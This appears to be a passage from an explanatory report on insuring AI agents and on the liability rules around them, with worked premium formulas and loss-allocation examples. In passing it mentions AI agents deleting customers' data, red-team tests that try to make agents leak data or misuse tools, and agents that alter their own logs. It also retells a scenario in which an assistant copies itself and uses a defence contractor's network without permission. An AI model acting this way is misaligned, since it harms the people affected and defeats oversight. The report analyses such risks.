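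Testudo's policy is closer to what the firm needs, because it can pay for a stranger's injury as well as a customer's financial loss. Testudo designed it for businesses that use other companies' AI and says it won't require invasive audits. But the policy covers errors "arising from AI outputs", and the insurer could argue that a deletion is an action rather than an output. Anthropic's business terms have the same problem. The firm might also have trouble qualifying if it built its own booking assistant on a developer's model, because Testudo doesn't insure companies that customise AI models to create applications. As a liability policy, it also wouldn't pay for the firm's own recovery costs.

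Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, combines insurance with automated review. It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would lose money whenever its reviewer missed a costly mistake, so it would have a stronger incentive to catch them than developers have under their liability caps. However, it announced only $10 million in funding in October, and a few large claims could use that up unless a bigger insurer backed it.

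### AIUC-1

AIUC both insures and certifies AI agents. It offers up to $50 million of cover per customer, and its policyholders include the voice AI company ElevenLabs. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. To earn a certificate, a company has to pass an outside audit of its controls. Testers also try to make its agent misbehave, for example by leaking data or using a tool unsafely, and they repeat these tests at least every quarter.

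The tests give the insurer information it would otherwise lack. CSIS considers this lack one of the main obstacles to insuring AI, since a company knows much more than its insurer about how it uses the technology. The companies with the riskiest agents have the most reason to buy cover, and any company may become less careful once it is insured. A Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI. With test results, an underwriter can refuse to cover an agent that fails, or charge more for one that barely passes. Repeating the tests matters when a developer can change the model or its default settings at any time.

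A certificate for the developer's agent provides less information about the deployer that gives the agent a live database password. Even an excellent agent could do a lot of damage in the salon software firm's badly configured system, and the developer's insurance might not help the firm much. Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes, so if the developer's contract caps its liability at $6,000, the firm would get at most $6,000 from a $50 million policy. The developer could use its insurance to offer customers a higher cap, and a customer would do well to ask for one.

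Cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers will check very carefully. Research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow and inconsistently enforced. AIUC could also be tempted to be lenient, because a demanding standard protects it from claims but may drive customers to a less demanding rival.

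### Pricing the agent's actions

Xu and colleagues propose pricing insurance by what an agent does in a particular customer's systems. They insure an "episode", which combines the customer, the task and the trace (the log of the agent's actions). Their software scores each action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs in the task and how clearly any damage could be traced to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file can't produce a claim.

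The expected payout for an episode is:

E[L] = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a loss, v is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused it, and S is the size of the loss. D is the deductible, C is the policy limit and ρ is any further share that the customer has agreed to bear. The premium adds two charges to the expected payout:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

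The θ term is a percentage added to the expected payout. CVaR₉₅ is the average payout in the worst 5% of cases, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for that risk.

To apply the formula to a year's cover, suppose the salon software firm has a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss that year, and its policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit. Suppose also that the cause is not in doubt and the insurer and the firm don't split the loss in any other way. The insurer would pay $50,000 after an accident, so the expected payout is $500. An accident accounts for one-fifth of the worst 5% of cases, so the average payout across those cases, CVaR₉₅, is $10,000. If θ is 20% and λ is 0.3, the premium is $600 plus $3,000, or $3,600. That is more than seven times the expected payout, and the firm would still bear half the loss if the accident happened.

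Xu and colleagues also argue that the insurer should require a review, a sandbox or some other control when the expected reduction in claims is at least as large as the extra cost. If one database deletion in 1,000 were wrong in the example, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of wrong deletions, like Anthropic's testers, would save the insurer an average of $6.80 per deletion. A $2 review would therefore be worthwhile.

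This rule is based on claims rather than harm. An action with a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss has an expected harm of $50, but the loss is below the deductible, so reviewing the action would save the insurer nothing. The firm would want the review if it had to pay for the loss. But if the loss fell on strangers who couldn't recover it from the firm, neither the firm nor the insurer would have a financial reason to require the review.

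### What the results are worth

In a simulation, Xu and colleagues cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. Charging everyone the same price made customers with little at risk drop out, and the price rose for the rest. But accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, because paying a premium only moves a loss to someone else.

Xu and colleagues studied prevention using logs from 1,000 real coding-agent runs. Choosing controls based on a run's log cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. This method matched the result of a panel of AI reviewers while sending 18.8% of runs for review, compared with 51.3% for the panel.

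However, Xu and colleagues only calculated what the controls would have saved if they had stopped those agents, using their own assumptions about how much of a loss each control prevents. A tired engineer who approves most dangerous commands would cut losses by far less than 72%. The risk score was also a modest predictor. In a separate test on 5,000 runs, it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

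The dollar amounts are the weakest part. Xu and colleagues based them on assumed scenarios and 31 public cases because there was not yet a history of settled claims involving AI agents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of the method's labels, which showed that the labelling rules were reasonable but did not test their predictions of what an accident would cost. The results are better evidence for matching the price and controls to what the agent can damage than for any particular premium.

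Insurers may have paid some claims without publishing them. A company that deletes its own database has little reason to announce an insurance payment, and a settlement with an injured customer may be confidential. Public lawsuits don't supply this information because, according to McMullin, most AI litigation so far has concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination. CSIS wants a federal incident database so that insurers don't have to wait to accumulate enough losses of their own.

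### When one fault reaches every customer

Insurers normally rely on accidents happening to different customers at different times. If each of 100 customers has an independent 1% chance of a $50,000 claim each year, the average annual cost per customer will be $500, give or take about $500. With 10,000 customers, the typical variation falls to about $50, so the insurer can set premiums with some confidence.

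That doesn't work if the customers all use the same model, because one faulty update could cause losses for all of them at once. Xu and colleagues show that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

q(1 − q)(E[Yˢʸˢ] − E[Yⁱᵈ])²

In this formula, q is the chance of a shared failure in a given year, E[Yˢʸˢ] is the average claim if one happens, and E[Yⁱᵈ] is the average claim otherwise. The formula doesn't include the number of customers, so selling more policies can't remove the risk.

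Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that costs the insurer an average of $20,000 per customer, while the average in other years is $500. The typical variation in the insurer's yearly cost per customer then stays above about $1,940, however many customers it has. An insurer with 10,000 customers paying $1,000 each would collect $10 million a year and usually pay out about $5 million. In the year of the faulty update, it would owe $200 million. The business might be profitable over a century, but the faulty update could come before the insurer had saved enough to cover it.

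An insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how many of its customers depend on one model, but only a few developers supply most of the leading models. CSIS argues that AI is worse than ordinary cyber risk in this respect, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at businesses around the world in 2024, an example CSIS also uses.

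Lower policy limits protect insurers. Some insurers are also discussing an exclusion for failures that affect many customers at once. Both measures would leave more of the loss with policyholders and the people they harm, who might not be able to collect much from the AI developer's insurer either. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Split equally among 10,000 businesses, that would be $30,000 each, before any claims from their customers.

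Governments have sometimes taken on the top layer of such losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States agreed to share the cost of catastrophic terrorism claims with insurers, and CSIS proposes preparing a similar arrangement for AI. An AI scheme would be harder to design, because one model can cause damage at thousands of companies in different industries, and somebody would have to certify that their losses had a common cause. The scheme would also need to charge developers and deployers according to their risk. Otherwise, taxpayers would partly pay for a company's decision to let its agents act unchecked.

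## How much of the loss returns to the firm that removed approval

In a hypothetical case, a deployer has turned off human approval and its agent deletes customers' data. The customers lose $2 million, and a court holds the deployer liable for all of it. The deployer's insurance excludes losses caused by AI. The agent's developer pays $100,000, the liability cap in its contract, and the deployer has $800,000 in assets.

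The customers recover $900,000 and bear the other $1.1 million. The deployer loses everything it has, which covers only 40% of the harm, so its retained share is 0.4. In the earlier cost model, a firm with that share dropped human review even if its reviewers were perfect, but still paid for cheap automated review.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each row of the table changes one part of the example.

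| Change | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Customers bear | Deployer's retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $1,100,000 | 0.4 |
| Affirmative cover with a $2 million limit | Premium only | $100,000 | $1,900,000 | $0 | 0 to 0.95 |
| Developer's cap is $1 million | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $200,000 | 0.4 |
| Deployer has $10 million of assets | $1,900,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | 0.95 |
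| Customers' contracts cap their claims at $240,000 in total | $140,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $1,760,000 | 0.07 |

Affirmative cover protects the customers completely, but its effect on the deployer depends on the premium. If the insurer charges more for an agent that works without approval, by the amount of the extra claims it expects, the deployer's share is 0.95. If the premium is the same either way, the share is zero, and the deployer has less reason to be careful than without insurance. A $200,000 deductible would raise the share to only 0.1.

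The higher cap reduces the customers' losses by $900,000. The deployer's share doesn't change, because the deployer loses all its assets either way. The developer's share rises from 5% to 50%, which gives the developer a much better reason to improve its automated reviewer.

A deployer with ample assets bears nearly the full cost of its choice. With perfect reviewers, it would leave 37% of actions unreviewed, compared with 33% if it bore the full cost.

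The last row uses the total cap from the salon software firm's contracts. A deployer that limits its customers' claims this tightly has a 0.07 share of the loss regardless of its wealth, so a firm's own terms can weaken its incentives more than a lack of money does.

The share also depends on the size of the accident. If the customers had lost $500,000, the original deployer would have paid $400,000, a share of 0.8. A firm with modest assets may therefore take enough care to prevent ordinary mistakes but too little to prevent a rare one that would bankrupt it.

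### Firms too poor to pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, and so takes too little care. They may also take up a risky activity that they would avoid if they had to pay for all its accidents.

Borrowing can reduce the deployer's share of the loss further. If a bank had lent the deployer $500,000 against its assets, the bank would normally get its money first. The owners would then have only $300,000 at stake, and the deployer's share would fall to 0.15.

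A deployer's lack of money weakens its incentive to use backups and sandboxes even more than its incentive to keep human approval. Approval makes a $2 million accident less likely, and a deployer with only $800,000 to lose gets 40% of that benefit. A backup might instead reduce the loss to $1 million, but the deployer would still lose its whole $800,000, so all the savings would go to the customers. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) finds that when people can control the size of the harm, it can be best to ban those who couldn't pay for it from the activity.

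Other factors can raise the deployer's share of the loss. If its owners expected another $400,000 in future profits, bankruptcy would cost them $1.2 million in all. Their share would then be 0.6, and the firm in the cost model would review 22% of actions. A parent company that had to pay for its subsidiary's accidents would also have a reason to supervise it.

### Strict liability

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for rare, extreme losses, so that reckless firms can't undercut careful ones. Strict liability would partly achieve this.

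In the $2 million example, it would change nothing, because the court has already held the deployer liable for the whole loss and the deployer has no more money to pay.

Strict liability could even make a poor firm less careful than negligence would. Suppose the deployer has a 2% chance of the $2 million accident each year, and requiring human approval for deletions would halve that chance for $12,000 a year. Approval would prevent an average of $20,000 of harm a year, which is more than it costs. Under strict liability, the deployer would save only 1% of its $800,000, or $8,000, so it wouldn't require approval. Under negligence, approval would count as reasonable care and free the deployer from liability, saving it 2% of $800,000, or $16,000, so it would require approval.

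Shavell's model produces the same result, but if a careful deployer has an accident anyway, its customers bear the loss because they recover nothing from it. A negligence rule also gives firms less reason to limit how many risky agents they run.

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found the opposite ranking when precautions cost money, as reviewers' wages do. Under strict liability, a firm that may go bankrupt pays for precautions partly with money that its victims would otherwise receive, so precautions cost the firm less. Because accidents in the example are rare, this effect reduces the $12,000 cost by only about 1%, and the deployer would still do without approval under strict liability.

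### Harm that nobody traces or sues over

A firm may also escape payment because nobody identifies it or proves a claim against it. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this problem from the inability to pay, though earlier work often treated the two as one. The difference matters because higher damages can make up for the times a rich firm escapes payment, but they can't extract more from a firm that has already lost everything.

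If customers win compensation after only half of such accidents, the original deployer's share of the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the rich deployer's falls from 0.95 to 0.475. In the cost model, the rich deployer would then also stop all human review.

Many victims would not reach court. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI that gives legal help, argues that proving liability often costs too much for an individual user. The same could easily be true for a salon that lost a month's bookings.

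*The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses the problem as a condition:

θG ≥ v

If customers can establish fault only half the time, the firm has to pay $4 million for a $2 million loss when they succeed, so that its average payment equals the loss and it faces the right incentive. But courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that set damages far above the loss, and the firm may not have the money. If courts allowed at most three times the loss, customers would have to be able to prove fault at least a third of the time. Better evidence of fault therefore reduces the extra damages needed.

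### Logs

Srinivasan proposes three rules for systems in which one company's agent passes work to another's. The first would require a log at every handoff that records which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Without these logs, a victim may be unable to show whose agent caused the harm. The second would require each agent to have a verifiable identity. The third would have legislators specify how the developers share liability, for example by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise.

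Logs help victims most when the company responsible can pay. Suppose logs raised the chance of a successful claim from 50% to 90%. The rich deployer's share of the loss would rise from 0.475 to 0.855, and it would go back to reviewing more than half of its agent's actions. The original deployer's share would rise only from 0.2 to 0.36, so it would still review none.

The main weakness is that the agent may be able to change the evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) warns that misbehaving agents may try to alter their own records. A useful rule would therefore have to require that the log be kept where the agent can't alter it, and preferably where the deployer can't either.

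### Identifying agents

A log doesn't help if nobody knows who runs the agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies bring in agents from other companies, and some of them use a defence contractor's network without permission. Months later, several of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the connection to the contractor's network.

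Arbel and colleagues call linking an agent's action to a person or company "thin" identification. Hugging Face faced this problem in July, when it disclosed an attack on its systems without knowing whose agents were responsible. Arbel and colleagues note that everyone who runs an agent risks liability and so has a reason to want it to be hard to trace. They don't expect voluntary identification to be enough.

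"Thick" identification separates one agent from another, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. One proposal for this is the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable people own. It would hold property and could be sued, and an action would count as the company's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The agents would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid actions that would make it pay damages. Its owners could also be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

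This would not help the customers in the $2 million example, because everyone already knows whose agent deleted the data. It might even leave them worse off, because a deployer could put its riskiest agent in an A-corp with $50,000, and the customers would then be claiming against a company even poorer than the original. The proposal would need to require a minimum level of assets or insurance to prevent this.

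### Joint and several liability

Joint and several liability, which Nguyen and colleagues propose for careless AI companies and users, would move more of the loss to the developer. Suppose a court puts 70% of the blame for the deletion on the deployer and 30% on the developer, and the customers can sue the developer in tort. If each company owes only its own share, the developer pays $600,000, the deployer pays its $800,000, and the customers bear the remaining $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays $1.2 million and the customers bear nothing.

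The deployer's retained share is 0.4 under both rules, so the proposal gives the deployer no added reason to be careful, though it does protect customers when the deployer can't pay. The developer would have a reason to make deployers more careful, for instance by not letting them turn off approval for deletions. This is the sort of case where Shavell expected wider liability to reduce risk, because the developer has money at stake and can control the deployer.

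One objection to the rule Nguyen and colleagues propose is that a developer with 30% of the blame pays 60% of the loss. They accept that the rule could slow innovation at small and medium-sized AI companies, but think the stronger incentive for safety is worth it. They also note that Nevada and Oregon, which usually make defendants pay only their own shares, keep joint and several liability for certain toxic spills.

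Courts can also divide an insolvent defendant's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. In a 1983 California case, a driver who was 20% to blame for an accident had to cover twice as much of the unpaid share as a defendant who was 10% to blame. Under that approach, customers who had carelessly kept no copies of their records would bear part of what the deployer couldn't pay.

### Compulsory insurance

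A deployer with few assets has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If it has $800,000 in assets and faces a 2% chance each year of a $2 million loss, full cover would cost at least $40,000 a year. Without insurance, its own expected loss is only $16,000, because it can't lose more than its assets. The other $24,000 would pay for protecting its customers.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows why a law requiring liability insurance might make firms safer or more careless. If the insurer can see whether the deployer requires human approval, it can cut the premium from $40,000 to $20,000 for a deployer that does. The deployer would then be willing to spend $12,000 on approval. If the insurer can't see this and charges everyone the same, approval saves the deployer nothing, whereas it would have saved $8,000 without insurance.

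A legal minimum for a firm's assets avoids this problem because the firm still has its own money at stake. But a $2 million minimum would shut the deployer out of the market even if its service was worth far more than the harm it caused. Shavell finds that the best minimum is therefore lower than the possible harm. Compulsory insurance is less likely to keep out a useful company, because the company can borrow against its future profits to pay the premium.

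Shavell also doubts that either requirement is a good idea when a firm's victims are its own customers. Customers who know a service is risky will pay less for it, which already gives the firm a reason to be careful. But salons may not know about the risk, and their clients don't choose the software supplier.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

An insurer loses money when its policyholders have accidents, so it has a reason to act as a kind of regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs insurers' efforts to reduce risk against the care that policyholders stop taking once insured. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, monitor customers, refuse cover, or make it conditional on particular safeguards. Some have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have underpriced risks to gain customers, or encouraged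 box-ticking and the hiding of information.

A 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia, cited by Shavell, compared American states over nearly three decades and found that wider car insurance coverage led to more traffic deaths. The study suggests that compulsory cover can increase risk when the insurer can't watch how people behave, although drivers and companies differ in many ways. In cyber insurance, research cited by CSIS found that security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced.

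Nuclear power is a more hopeful comparison. American plant owners insure much of their property through a company they own together, which gives each a reason to care how safely the others operate. But a federal regulator also oversees the plants and keeps inspectors on site, so it is hard to know how much of their safety record is due to the insurer.

Trout recommends a similar arrangement for the largest AI developers. They would have to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised insurer they owned jointly. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned, because it would be insuring itself. Trout works at the AI insurer AIUC, though other organisations funded the research.

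Trout's argument gives little support to a law requiring every salon software firm to buy a standard policy. Trout sees much less potential for insurers to reduce small risks and accidents that harm a firm's own customers, because the market already punishes those to some extent. Trout also considers a broad mandate with low limits and weak conditions the worse option.

Agents may at least be easier for insurers to monitor than drivers were, because their settings and logs record what they can access and whether they need approval. An insurer could check whether a deployer's agent can delete live data without approval and set the premium to match, much as Xu and colleagues propose. Yao argues that insurance determines who pays but encourages carelessness unless liability depends on whether the firm checked its agent's limits. There is no evidence yet on whether AI insurers' customers have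 fewer accidents.

### Approvers in name only

Stronger liability could also bring back human approval in a form that protects the firm and hardly anyone else. Suppose courts treat having a human approver as reasonable care, without asking how many mistakes that person catches. The deployer hires someone who refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. Expected harm falls by $5,440 a year, from $40,000 to $34,560. But the deployer avoids its entire expected liability of $16,000, so it would pay up to that amount for a check that prevents about a third as much harm.

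The customers would be worse off with the approver. Accidents would be slightly rarer, but the customers would recover nothing after one instead of $900,000, so their expected loss would rise from $22,000 to $34,560 a year. The person who clicked "approve" would also be likely to take the blame inside the company.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this kind of result compliance theatre, in which audits pass while the harm continues. It proposes judging firms by measured harm instead of procedures. A court could apply this to human approval by asking the firm for its reviewers' catch rate. A firm that had never tested its reviewers would then find it harder to cite them in its defence.

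### When liability deters useful automation

Making a firm pay for all the harm it causes needn't stop it from using agents. In the cost model, a firm with perfect reviewers would still leave a third of actions unreviewed. If courts doubled the damages and the firm never escaped liability, it would pay twice the loss (a share of 2) and review every action, raising the total cost from $1.83 to $2.00 per action. Doubled damages make sense only if firms escape liability about half the time, and courts don't have good figures on how often they do.

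Uncertainty about the rules may deter firms more than the damages do. The same book warns that when penalties are severe and rules are unclear, firms can end up avoiding uses the regulator would have allowed. A clear rule on when an agent must ask before deleting data would reduce this risk.

Logging and insurance duties also have fixed costs that are harder for small firms to absorb. In a study the book cites, Frey and Presidente found that the EU's data protection law reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales. Smaller firms bore a disproportionate part of that cost. Small firms are also the least able to pay for a $2 million accident, so exempting them from the new duties would leave out the deployers whose customers most need protection.
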